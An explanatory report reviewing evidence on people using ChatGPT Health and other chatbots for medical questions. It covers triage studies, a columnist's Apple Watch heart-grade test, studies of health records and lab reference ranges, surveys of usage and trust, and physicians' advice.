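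The study enrolled 1,470 adults between November 2023 and October 2024 and recorded their plans before and after the assessment. The team then looked for visits in CUF's records and emailed people who had none. A third of those who gave their plans at both points changed them after reading the report. Of the 717 whose original plan and later behaviour were known, only 41% got the level of care they had first intended. More people used primary care than had planned to (42% against 16%), and fewer saw a specialist (30% against 50%).

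A panel of CUF doctors judged whether patients outside the emergency department had chosen suitable care. The panel rated 30% of the original plans as appropriate, compared with 64% of the visits that followed. The report seems to have contributed little to this improvement, because the share of appropriate plans had risen only to 35% immediately after people read it. The app then offered bookable options, such as a video consultation. Cotte and colleagues could not separate the effect of the advice from the convenience of the booking links.

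The study also had no control group, so it could not show how many people would have changed their minds anyway as they got better or worse. Fewer than one in twenty of the people invited took part, partly because they had to share the report with CUF. That requirement favoured people who already intended to see a CUF doctor. The German research ministry paid for the work with European Union money. Several authors, including the one who did the statistical analysis, work for Ada, although a CUF statistician audited the results.

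More patients made an emergency visit (21%) than had planned one (13%), although the paper's discussion mentions fewer emergency visits. The increase isn't necessarily a failure, because doctors considered 95 of the 132 emergency visits they reviewed appropriate, and 54 of those 95 patients had not originally planned to go. Of the 96 people who had planned an emergency visit, 37 chose something else. Doctors could assess 29 of them and thought 27 had been right to stay away. Of the other two, one had pneumonia and the other a suspected wrist fracture, and both had ignored the tool's advice to seek emergency care.

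In a randomised trial by Kopka and colleagues, which Cotte and colleagues cite, laypeople who used a diagnostic support system raised their triage accuracy from 53% to 65% without missing urgent cases more often. They changed their judgement of urgency 27% of the time, compared with 17% for people using a general-purpose language model.

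## Tests on real lab results, records and wearable data

Linked data can supply some of the facts that people left out in the Oxford trial, but they also give the model far more numbers to misread, as it did in the best-known test of the January version.

### A grade for ten years of heart data

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, linked ten years of his Apple Watch data to ChatGPT, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He asked for simple scores on his heart health and longevity, and ChatGPT gave him an F. His column also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026).

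When Fowler questioned the grade, ChatGPT described it as a blunt reading of device data and offered a more useful score if he linked his medical records. He did, and the grade rose to a D. Fowler's doctor rejected the F and said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that an insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove ChatGPT wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research who studies AI in medicine, called the analysis "baseless".

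Fowler then repeated the question several times and got grades ranging from F to B. Across conversations, ChatGPT lost track of his age, his sex and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes did not use blood tests it had access to. The grades from Anthropic's Claude varied less, from C to B−.

OpenAI told Fowler that it could not reproduce the swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the linked sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. A slight difference in weighting doesn't easily explain a range from F to B, although forgetting the patient's age and sex might. OpenAI has not published figures on whether the July version is more consistent.

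The question was also part of the problem. Medicine has no standard A-to-F scale for heart health, so ChatGPT had to make one up each time. Doctors usually estimate cardiovascular risk with a formula such as the American Heart Association's PREVENT, which uses factors such as age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and smoking. ChatGPT could have explained this and declined to give a grade, as it did when Fowler asked when he would die. He was happier with its answers to narrower requests, such as plotting his data or showing how his activity had changed after he had children.

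### What a watch measures and what it estimates

ChatGPT based much of the poor grade it gave on VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during hard exercise. Laboratories measure this by analysing a person's breath through a mask during a treadmill test, while an Apple Watch estimates it from heart rate and movement. Apple says its fitness measures have been validated, but independent researchers found that the estimates were 13% too low on average, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A man whose true value is 40 would see about 35, which might put him in a lower fitness category.

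A doctor would treat that 35 as a rough estimate, but ChatGPT treated it as a clinical finding and gave it great weight, even though it also had Fowler's blood pressure and cholesterol. It also gave weight to heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats. Poor sleep, alcohol and stress can change this measure from one day to the next, and Topol warned against basing a judgement mainly on it.

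Fowler's recorded resting heart rate also jumped whenever he got a new watch. ChatGPT had advised him to ask his doctor about a "notable increase" in that rate, but part of the increase may have come from the change of watch. Apple Health labels readings with the device that took them, so a program could check whether a sudden change coincides with a new watch before attributing it to the heart.

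If a watch always reads low by the same amount, the error cancels out when the user compares this month with last month. Trends from one device are therefore more reliable than its absolute numbers, and a chart that combines data from several devices needs extra care.

OpenAI said it had written custom code to organise health data and put them in context. Topol thought the task needed a dedicated model that accounts for noise in the readings and links the readings to people's later health. A general chatbot can have little basis for a health forecast even if it calculates Fowler's average heart rate correctly.

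### A record search that went better

In the same week, Amy Gleason, an adviser to the federal agency that runs Medicare, told a very different story at an event in San Francisco. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* recounts both. Gleason's 27-year-old daughter, Morgan, has juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare autoimmune disease, and takes 21 medicines a day. She was rejected from a trial of CAR-T, a treatment that uses modified immune cells, because she also had ulcerative colitis.

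Morgan uploaded her records to ChatGPT Health and asked it to find another trial. It suggested the same one, because her records seemed to show a milder form of colitis that the trial did not exclude. It also found a line in an old tonsil biopsy report that recommended checking for autoimmune disease. Gleason said everyone had missed this line during the 15 months it took to get a diagnosis.

MedCity News doesn't report a doctor's opinion on the colitis or the trial's response, and Gleason was at the event to discuss her agency's own health-technology program. The story is still plausible, because language models are well suited to finding one line in a long record. A doctor can also confirm that the line is there by opening the biopsy report, whereas Fowler's grade had no source document to check it against.

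One person's test can show that a failure or a success is possible. Fowler also showed that some of the grades had to be wrong, because he repeated his question and the same heart got both an F and a B. But neither story shows how often users get a bad answer or a useful discovery, and both attracted attention because they were striking. No reporter or researcher appears to have published a similar test of the July version, so it is unclear whether it would grade Fowler more sensibly.

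### The same questions with and without a record

A Google team has tested on a much larger scale whether records improve a chatbot's answers. In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched 2,257 health questions with 1,945 real, de-identified patient records. The questions came from web searches, typical chatbot conversations and patients' calls to their clinics.

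Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question in three ways: with no record, with a summary of about 270 words, and with the full clinical notes, which averaged nearly 13,000 words. The summary gave the patient's basic details, conditions and medicines. Clinicians rated the answers to 95 of the questions, and a language model rated the full set. Ratings ran from −1 to 1.

| | No record | Short summary | Full notes |
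|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, rated by clinicians | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Helpfulness, rated by a model on the same subset | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Clear next steps, rated by clinicians | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Agreement with medical consensus, rated by clinicians | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Answers that the model flagged for timing errors | Not applicable | 2.8% | 5.7% |

The gain in helpfulness is large. One question was about the meaning of a fast heartbeat, and the matching record showed that the patient's heartbeat had been fast for some time and that she also had weight loss and chronic fatigue. Gemini gave a sound general explanation without the record, but when given the record it pointed out that the heartbeat might help explain her other symptoms. The raters could see the records, which put general answers at a disadvantage, but that is fair if the aim is to help a particular patient.

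The clinicians found no significant improvement in safety or accuracy. Scores for some of these qualities were already close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

Clinicians rated Gemini's answers no more helpful when it had the full notes than when it had the short summary, and the rate of timing errors doubled with the full notes. Gemini sometimes treated discontinued medicines as current or described events from years ago as recent. When one patient asked about a laboratory culture taken in November, it attributed the test to an abscess and a course of antibiotics from August. The model that rated the answers still gave higher scores to those based on the full notes, which is a reason to be careful with scores from automatic graders, including those on HealthBench.

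When a patient asked about mammogram results that were not in the short summary, Gemini invented some. With the full notes, it correctly reported that the results were missing. A record could also make Gemini's answers too narrow. When a patient asked how to treat red skin, it considered only conditions already in the patient's history. Clinicians flagged the answer as potentially harmful because it ignored other causes and did not clearly tell the patient to see a doctor.

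Sayres and colleagues then had a second program revise the answers the automatic rater had flagged, which removed 98% of the timing errors. The same rater scored the revisions, so the true improvement may be smaller, but the result suggests that developers can fix many of these mistakes.

The patients had an average of eight chronic conditions, so the benefit may be smaller for a healthy 30-year-old. ChatGPT also uses different models from those in the study and receives records in a different form. Even so, the study suggests that much of the value of linking records comes from an accurate list of conditions and medicines, which ChatGPT asks users to review during setup.

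### Lab results and shifting normal ranges

Explaining a lab result requires knowing the normal range. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, tested whether three older OpenAI models gave consistent normal ranges. They sent 726,000 requests, always about a 30-year-old man or woman of the same height and weight, and analysed 246,842 answers covering 47 lab measurements.

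For a typical measurement, the standard deviation was 16% of the average for the upper limit and 27% for the lower limit. If the upper limit averaged 40, for example, many answers would fall between 34 and 46, so a result of 42 could count as high in one conversation and normal in the next. The limits vary because a language model generates text partly at random.

Some answers were very wrong. For ciclosporin, a drug that transplant patients take, one model multiplied the recommended blood level by the patient's weight, which raised the upper limit from 200 to 14,000. The newest model in the study, GPT-4o, was far more consistent than GPT-3.5, and current models are probably even better.

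Meyer and colleagues recommend always including the laboratory's own range in the question. A linked record can include that range, an advantage over typing only the number into the chat.

There is less evidence on how well patients understand their own lab results with a chatbot's help. In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, 131 adults tried an assistant on a test version of a portal. They gave it an average usability score of 81 out of 100, and 77% were very or extremely likely to use it again, but these ratings do not measure whether its explanations were correct. Stanford Health Care uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft explanations for patients, but its doctors can check and edit each draft before sending it, according to Applied Radiology's *Stanford Tests AI Tool to Help Clinicians Explain Imaging and Lab Results* (2025).

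### When a flagged result means nothing

Laboratories usually set a normal range to cover the middle 95% of healthy people, so 1 healthy person in 20 falls outside it on any one test. If a healthy woman has 20 independent tests, the chance that all are normal is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. She has a 64% chance of at least one result outside the range and a 26% chance of two or more.

The chance is somewhat lower on a real panel, because some measurements tend to rise and fall together. Some limits also work differently, such as those for cholesterol, which reflect the risk of heart disease and not the middle 95% of healthy people. But bigger panels produce more false alarms. With 100 independent tests, more than 99% of healthy people would get at least one flag. Function Health, which users can link to ChatGPT, sells panels of about that size.

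Suppose a healthy 34-year-old woman has a white cell count of 3.9 thousand per microlitre, below her laboratory's range of 4.0 to 11.0. Her other 19 results are normal, and her last two counts were 4.2 and 4.0.

A poor answer would call this leukopenia, list viral infections, lupus, bone marrow disease and leukaemia as possible causes, and suggest a supplement to support her immune system. All four can lower the count, but the list leaves out the most likely explanation, that nothing is wrong. An answer that only called the result normal would also be poor, because she can see that it was flagged.

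A good answer would begin with a plain statement that the count is just below the range and, on its own, is unlikely to mean she is ill. Patients want this kind of statement, according to *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a review of studies on online lab results. The answer would also explain that about 1 healthy person in 40 falls below the lower limit, and that a change from 4.0 to 3.9 is well within normal variation. It would end with questions about fevers, frequent infections and new medicines, and a suggestion to ask her doctor whether to repeat the test.

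Linked data would help a great deal here, because her record could change that advice. If it listed methimazole, a thyroid drug that in rare cases causes a dangerous loss of white blood cells, she should call her doctor about the same result, and urgently if she had a fever.

Unexplained findings can cause lasting worry. The review *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* describes a survey of 2,049 people whose scans had shown small nodules. Six to eight weeks later, almost half reported some distress about them, and 7% reported severe distress. People who had not heard about the nodules promptly from a clinician were more distressed. Only about 6% of the people in the underlying trial responded, and a nodule is more frightening than a slightly low blood count. Still, a chatbot could spare someone a long wait for reassurance by explaining a harmless flagged result well, or make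 that wait much worse by explaining it poorly.

### Scans and clinical notes in plain language

Researchers have studied scan reports more thoroughly than lab results. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies in which language models rewrote a total of 12,922 reports. Of these studies, 35 used OpenAI's models. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 4.04 out of 5 for the rewritten reports and 2.16 for the originals.

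About 7.2% of the rewritten reports contained an error, and 0.9% contained one that mattered clinically. The 0.9% figure comes from only two studies, which found 38 such reports among 4,037. Most studies in the review used GPT-4 or older models, so current error rates may well be lower. None looked at patients putting their own reports into a chatbot.

The readers were also rating their own understanding, and a trial that tested people's understanding found a much smaller benefit. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 803 people to read either a brain scan report or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking. The simplified version raised the average score on a seven-point quiz only from 5.61 to 5.78. More than 80% of participants had a degree and most did well with the original, so people who find medical language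 harder might benefit more.

The simplified report did not reduce anxiety, which averaged 3.24 in that group and 3.23 in the other. People who understood their report better tended to be slightly more anxious. The participants weren't reading about their own brains, so the trial can't show how patients would react, but it suggests that plain language alone may not calm people.

In a smaller Colorado study, described by KFF Health News, researchers asked four patients about ChatGPT's summaries of 30 scan reports. In 108 of 118 responses, the patients said the summary made the report clearer. The researchers also found that ChatGPT sometimes gave a finding too much or too little emphasis, and that in a few responses patients were more confused than before.

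Clinical notes are harder to summarise because they combine test results with a doctor's reasoning and plans. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (2026), Han, Barnes and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to summarise notes on 50 patients in a children's heart intensive care unit. Ten parents of other heart patients and eight cardiologists shared the reviewing. The parents rated the summaries' helpfulness between 3.25 and 3.36 on a four-point scale, and the cardiologists rated it 2.97.

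The doctors rated the summaries 3.19 for accuracy and 3.04 for completeness. The researchers had asked for text that a pupil aged about 11 to 14 could read, but the summaries were written at the level of a 15- or 16-year-old. The parents still found them clear. None of the parents had a medical background, so they may have struggled to notice when a summary left out something important, even with the original note beside it.

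## What usage figures and surveys show

Hundreds of millions of people now ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to OpenAI's own records. Polling organisations ask samples of Americans what they do with the answers. The main US polls of 2026 all ended before the July launch, so they describe chatbot use in general, not use of the version launched that month.

### How OpenAI counts health questions

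At the start of January 2026, more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, and one in four of them sent at least one prompt about healthcare, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). More than 40 million people asked about healthcare each day, so the about 200 million who asked in a given week did so on only one or two days on average. Healthcare made up more than 5% of all messages, or billions a week.

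These are worldwide figures, though the report is subtitled "How Americans are navigating the system with ChatGPT". Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* presented the daily count as a count of Americans. OpenAI has not given a daily count for the United States.

On 7 January, OpenAI put the weekly total at more than 230 million. It had also changed the label from "healthcare" to "health and wellness", which probably explains most of the difference from the earlier figure. OpenAI still gave 230 million on 18 June, though that post may have repeated the January number. Five weeks later, the launch post gave a figure of more than 300 million people with "health-related questions". Some of that rise is probably real growth, but the label had changed again.

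OpenAI does not define a health question in any of these announcements, so the total may include both people who ask about chest pain and people who want a low-salt recipe. It also includes people who get bad advice, because it measures use rather than benefit.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of people who have linked medical records or Apple Health data since July.

### When people ask, and from where

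OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm local time. If weekends also count as outside clinic hours, 73% of the week falls outside them, as does about 60% of waking time for someone who sleeps eight hours a night. The figure is therefore compatible with people asking about their health at all times of day, and a little more often in the evening.

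OpenAI counted health messages from "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. Over four weeks in late 2025, people there sent an average of more than 580,000 a week. OpenAI does not say what share of all US health messages this represents, but two of its tables allow an estimate. One lists the number of hospital-desert messages by state, and the other appears to list them as a percentage of each state's health messages. Together they imply that the national share was roughly 0.4%.

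OpenAI's text describes Wyoming's 4.15% as its share of all hospital-desert messages, which can't be right, because Oregon has a lower percentage and sent 16 times as many of them. The table of message counts is labelled as a month's total but adds up to about 555,000, close to the weekly average. If both tables cover the same period, the 0.4% figure holds whether that period is a week or a month.

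That share is small for a group so prominent in OpenAI's case for the product. OpenAI does not say how many Americans live that far from a hospital, so the figure can't show whether these people ask more than others. The definition also leaves out anyone who lives near a hospital but can't get an appointment.

### What people ask

OpenAI has not published a breakdown of health questions by type, but Microsoft has published one for its chatbot, Copilot. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Health* in April, analysed more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026, about 22% of them from the United States. Software removed names and other identifying details, and a language model summarised each conversation and sorted it by purpose.

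| Purpose | Share of health conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General health information | 40.7% | How a medicine works |
| Research and study | 11.6% | Preparing for an exam |
| Symptoms and health concerns | 10.9% | A new or unexpected symptom |
| Medical paperwork | 9.8% | Forms, letters and notes |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 9.0% | A meal plan |
| Conditions and ongoing care | 8.0% | Managing a chronic illness |
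| Emotional wellbeing | 3.9% | Coping with stress |
| Finding care | 3.1% | A nearby specialist |
| Insurance and costs | 2.7% | What a plan covers |
| Apps and devices | 0.4% | Setting up a tracker |

More than a fifth of these conversations involved study or paperwork, which counted as "health" under a broad definition. Personal questions about symptoms and conditions made up 19%. The true share is probably higher, because someone who asks a general question about what causes a swollen leg may well be asking about their own.

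The mix of uses on ChatGPT may differ. Paperwork and academic work were concentrated on desktop computers, while people on phones asked more about their own symptoms. Questions about symptoms and emotional health also rose in the evening and at night. This is better evidence that people need help after hours than OpenAI's overall figure.

About one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, a parent or a partner. This is awkward for a product that draws on the account holder's own records. OpenAI advises using a separate account or project in such cases, but a parent with a feverish child may not stop to set one up.

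Explaining lab or scan results is one of the main uses OpenAI promotes for linked records, but it accounted for 12.8% of the symptom category, or about 1.4% of all the health conversations. It looks far more common in surveys because they count everyone who has ever done it, and most people do not get blood tests very often.

### How many Americans ask, and the source of the 32%

Harvard's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?*, an interview on the university's news site, reports that about 32% of adults have used chatbots for medical advice and 68% have used search engines. The article gives no source, but both figures match a poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation. KFF surveyed 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March. In the previous year, 29% had used an AI tool or chatbot for information or advice about their physical health and 16% about their mental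 health. In total, 32% had done at least one of these, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

Other pollsters asked different questions and found similar numbers. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked about chatbots in October 2025 (Fierce Healthcare, *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*) and again in June 2026 (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a survey that Gallup ran with West Health, a group of nonprofits. KFF (2026) ran a second poll in May.

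| Survey | Dates | US adults | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 20–26 October 2025 | 5,111 | Get health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| Gallup | 27 October–22 December 2025 | 5,660 | Have used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Used one for physical or mental health in the past year | 32% |
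| KFF | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | Use one for health at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34% |

The figures in the last column rise partly because the surveys worded their questions differently. Pew's June survey listed eight specific reasons, which may have reminded people of occasions they had forgotten. Gallup's articles give no time period for the 25%, but an Associated Press story carried by PBS (2026) describes it as use within the past 30 days. KFF's own trend is firmer evidence of growth. Its figure for monthly use rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026.

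All these surveys rely on people remembering when they used AI and knowing that it was AI. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and someone who reads one may not think of it as asking a chatbot. In Gallup's survey, 55% of recent users said they had used AI built into web searches, close to the 61% who had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot. ChatGPT is probably the main chatbot people use for health information. *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, from the market research firm EMARKETER, cites the firm's January survey, in which 84% of people who used AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini.

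OpenAI's January report gives a much higher figure, stating that three in five US adults had used AI for their health in the past three months, according to an OpenAI survey. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) says the survey behind the report was of ChatGPT users and was run with an AI tool called Knit. If the three-in-five figure came from that survey, it applies to people who already used ChatGPT, not to US adults in general.

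### Why they ask

In KFF's first poll, the most common reason for using AI for health was wanting quick information or support, which 65% of those who had used it called a major reason. Of these users, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider, the situation linked records suit best.

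About a fifth gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and about as many had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. The second problem was far more common among users under 30 (38%) than among those aged 50 and over (6%). A Gallup survey, reported in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026), found that 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. In the same survey, 42% of recent users said one reason was that they wanted help outside business hours.

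OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis, but a quarter of American adults told Pew that they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms. About 15% of adults, or about 40 million people, use them for triage, to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's first poll put that figure at 16%.

### How far they trust the answers

The share of users who trust the answers depends heavily on the survey question. In KFF's first poll, 69% of those who had used AI for their physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. Recent users in Gallup's survey split almost evenly between trusting it, distrusting it and neither, and only 4% trusted it strongly. When Pew asked about accuracy in October, 18% rated the chatbots extremely or very accurate, according to Healthcare Dive. In June, 47% of the people in Pew's survey who used chatbots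 for health information called the information extremely or very helpful, and 48% called it somewhat helpful.

These results are compatible if most people treat a chatbot as a useful but unreliable source. That is sensible as long as they can spot its errors. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true, rising to 69% among those who used AI for health at least monthly. Participants in the Oxford trial were poor at choosing among a chatbot's suggestions, which is a reason to doubt that confidence.

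### Who skips the doctor

Gallup also asked whether, in the past 30 days, people had skipped a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of information from AI (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Among recent users, 14% said yes, and 84% still saw a provider.

West Health and Gallup project this 14% to about 14 million adults. However, they estimate that 66 million Americans have used AI for health, and 14% of that is about 9 million. They most likely asked the question of a wider group, because 2,407 respondents (43% of the sample) answered it, while only 25% said they had used AI for health information.

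KFF found that 58% of people who had used AI for their physical health followed up with a doctor, and 42% of those who had used it for their mental health saw a professional afterward. These figures look worse than Gallup's, but many of these people had asked about things that needed no appointment, so Gallup's question better measures how much care people gave up. Neither question distinguishes postponed visits from visits that never happened.

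The answers also don't show whether skipping an appointment was a mistake. Doing so saves money and frees up a slot if the patient has a cold, but may be fatal if they have a blood clot. Doctors in the Portuguese study of a symptom checker reviewed decisions of this kind, but no survey has included a similar review of the 14%, which would require their medical records.

### Who would share their records

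In KFF's first poll, 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes. That is 13% of all adults. Of those who had uploaded such information, 65% were concerned about its privacy, though only a quarter were very concerned. Among all adults, 77% were concerned.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked people who use chatbots for health how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with a chatbot. Of these, 29% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. The question did not mention linking a hospital account, which shares years of records at once.

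EMARKETER expects record linking to catch on more slowly than general health questions. It cites an April survey by Tebra, which sells software to medical practices. Among people who used ChatGPT for health, 17% had uploaded bloodwork, 11% had uploaded prescriptions, and 34% had never uploaded any health information. The forecast is plausible, but linking an account once is less work than uploading every new result, so some people who never uploaded anything may still link their records.

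### How often the answers are wrong

In Gallup's survey, 11% of recent users said that AI had given them health advice they believed was unsafe. This isn't an error rate, because some of that advice may have been sound and people can't report mistakes they didn't notice. For example, someone wrongly told that an asthma attack can wait until tomorrow may be satisfied with the answer at the time.

In July, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, told reporters that the latest GPT-5 models recommended immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time when it was needed. They also avoided sending people there needlessly 99% of the time, Fierce Healthcare reported. These figures come from OpenAI's evaluations, not from users' conversations, and the launch post published the same day does not include them. Such results depend heavily on the cases tested, since the January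 version recognised all of Mount Sinai's textbook emergencies but usually missed the asthma attack.

Measuring errors in ordinary use requires examining real conversations. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) uses public collections of chatbot conversations to study how people ask about health, including when they leave out context or ask leading questions that can push a chatbot to agree with them. A question like "this is just a pulled muscle, right?" makes a reassuring answer more likely, and a test written by physicians may not include such questions.

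*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, a study published in October 2026, assesses safety using real ChatGPT conversations from four countries in the Global South, sorted with a version of Microsoft's categories. The conversations run from December 2022 to February 2026, so they cover several generations of models but not the ones used in the July version.

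## What physicians advise and warn against

Doctors who write about chatbots mostly want patients to use them to understand their care and prepare for appointments. Many also tell patients not to rely on a chatbot to decide whether an emergency can wait or whether to stop a medicine. They disagree about whether patients should use chatbots to interpret test results or look for the causes of new symptoms, and about how much of their medical history patients should share with a chatbot.

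Physicians' advice cannot make up for the missing error rates. A doctor can recognise a dangerous answer and may see what the patient did with it, but patients often don't mention using a chatbot. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). In the survey, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI, while 30% thought most of their patients probably used it. Most of the published advice also predates the July launch and concerns older models.

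### What the warnings rest on

In *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* (Perrone, 2026), Lloyd Minor, the dean of Stanford's medical school, says people should never rely on a language model alone for a major medical decision, or even a smaller one. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, is more enthusiastic about chatbots. But he and others told Perrone that people should skip the chatbot and get immediate help for symptoms that could signal an emergency, such as chest pain, shortness of breath or a severe headache.

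The advice about chest pain would still apply even if chatbots made very few mistakes. The cause may be a heart attack or a strained muscle, and telling them apart can require an ECG and a blood test, which a chatbot can't do. Time spent typing also delays treatment.

Other warnings depend on research about chatbots, much of it from the Mount Sinai and Oxford studies. Lin cites both in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a March post for the American Academy of Family Physicians' journal. He concludes that chatbots must get much better at asking for information that patients don't know is relevant, and the Oxford trial supports this well. He also repeats the claim that ChatGPT's crisis banner appeared less often for patients with a suicide method in mind, but Mount Sinai's counts support it only weakly.

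Two articles misreport the Mount Sinai result. In *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'*, an article for Columbia University's medical school, Rossillo writes that the chatbot under-triaged more than half of its cases, but that figure applied only to the emergencies. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, a report for the broadcaster NPR, Riddle (2026) merges the asthma patient and the diabetic patient into one person. Several doctors who warn about missed emergencies may all be relying on the same four vignettes.

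Doctors' stories from their own practice are at least independent of those studies. In Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026), Wachter describes an AI tool advising a patient to try ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, for testicular cancer. Wachter thought the drug itself would probably do no harm, but the patient risked going without proper treatment for a treatable cancer.

### The positions of ECRI and the AMA

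ECRI, a nonprofit patient-safety organisation, put the misuse of chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes chatbots that suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended needless tests and invented body parts. In response to a question that only someone in an operating theatre would ask, one chatbot approved placing an electrosurgery electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, which could have caused burns.

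ECRI tested general chatbots and left out those designed for health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The ranking therefore does not evaluate ChatGPT Health. The center, a Massachusetts patient-safety agency, also says ECRI picks the hazards it considers most urgent, not necessarily those that cause the most frequent or severe harm. Still, ECRI's tests of ordinary ChatGPT are more relevant now than in January, because the July version of ChatGPT Health works inside ordinary conversations.

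The AMA's advice to patients is harder to follow than it looks. In a March leaflet, the AMA (2026) tells them not to rely on AI if they are sick or hurt, and never to enter private information. In May, it published five prompts for patients and warned them never to use chatbots in emergencies or rely on them for diagnosis or treatment decisions. The first prompt is a good one, but it also begins a diagnosis by having patients describe their symptoms and ask for common causes, how these differ and which details would narrow them down.

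Taken literally, the leaflet's rule on private information would forbid linking medical records. Yet in the AMA's *Four AI prompts to help prepare for your doctor's appointment*, Wachter points out that a chatbot will probably answer "I'm short of breath" differently if it is also given the patient's history of blood clots. Patients can follow both pieces of advice by mentioning the clots but leaving out their name. They can't easily do that with a linked hospital account, because it is already tied to their name.

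The AMA has also asked Congress for stronger safeguards on chatbots, particularly in mental health care. The policies the AMA adopted at its annual meeting call for physicians to oversee AI, but they cover tools for clinicians and insurers, not consumer chatbots.

### What doctors want patients to ask

In the AMA survey, 70% of physicians thought patients' use of general chatbots for health had a positive effect or made no difference. Physicians were also asked how much they wanted their own patients to use AI for each of nine tasks. The table leaves out physicians who had no strong feelings.

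| Task | Never or rarely want it | Sometimes or definitely want it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about medicines and side effects | 17% | 68% |
| General health questions | 15% | 64% |
| Personal questions about their own health | 24% | 55% |
| Reviewing the last visit note | 22% | 50% |
| Interpreting lab results | 37% | 43% |
| Interpreting new symptoms before a visit | 35% | 40% |
| Second opinions on diagnosis or treatment | 40% | 37% |
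| Interpreting scans and scan reports | 46% | 31% |
| Interpreting pathology results | 49% | 31% |

About a quarter of physicians said they would "never" want patients to use AI for scans or pathology. In its summary, the AMA states that nearly half gave this answer, but that figure includes those who chose "rarely". The wording of the tasks probably also affected the answers. Support for asking AI about a new symptom was 15 percentage points lower than for asking it a personal health question, although a question about a new symptom is usually a personal health question.

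These are preferences, and physicians have reasons for them besides safety, such as not wanting to spend an appointment correcting a chatbot. The survey also began about a week after OpenAI announced the January version, so few of the physicians could have had patients who used it.

### Explaining terms and preparing questions

Doctors agree most about using AI alongside a doctor's care. Marc Succi, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, advises people to use AI to become better patients, not their own doctors, according to AARP's *More People Are Turning to AI for Health Advice*. Adam Rodman, a hospital physician who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, told Riddle that a good time to use a chatbot is just before or just after seeing a doctor.

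Some patients describe the benefit similarly. Burt Rosen, who has two kinds of cancer, told Michigan Public that he uses AI to put his test results into plain English. He no longer needs his oncologist to explain his scans, so they can spend the appointment planning next steps. Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI* describes how Judith Miller, 77, asked the chatbot Claude about an imaging result and felt better prepared for her follow-up. Both patients had a doctor who could correct a wrong explanation.

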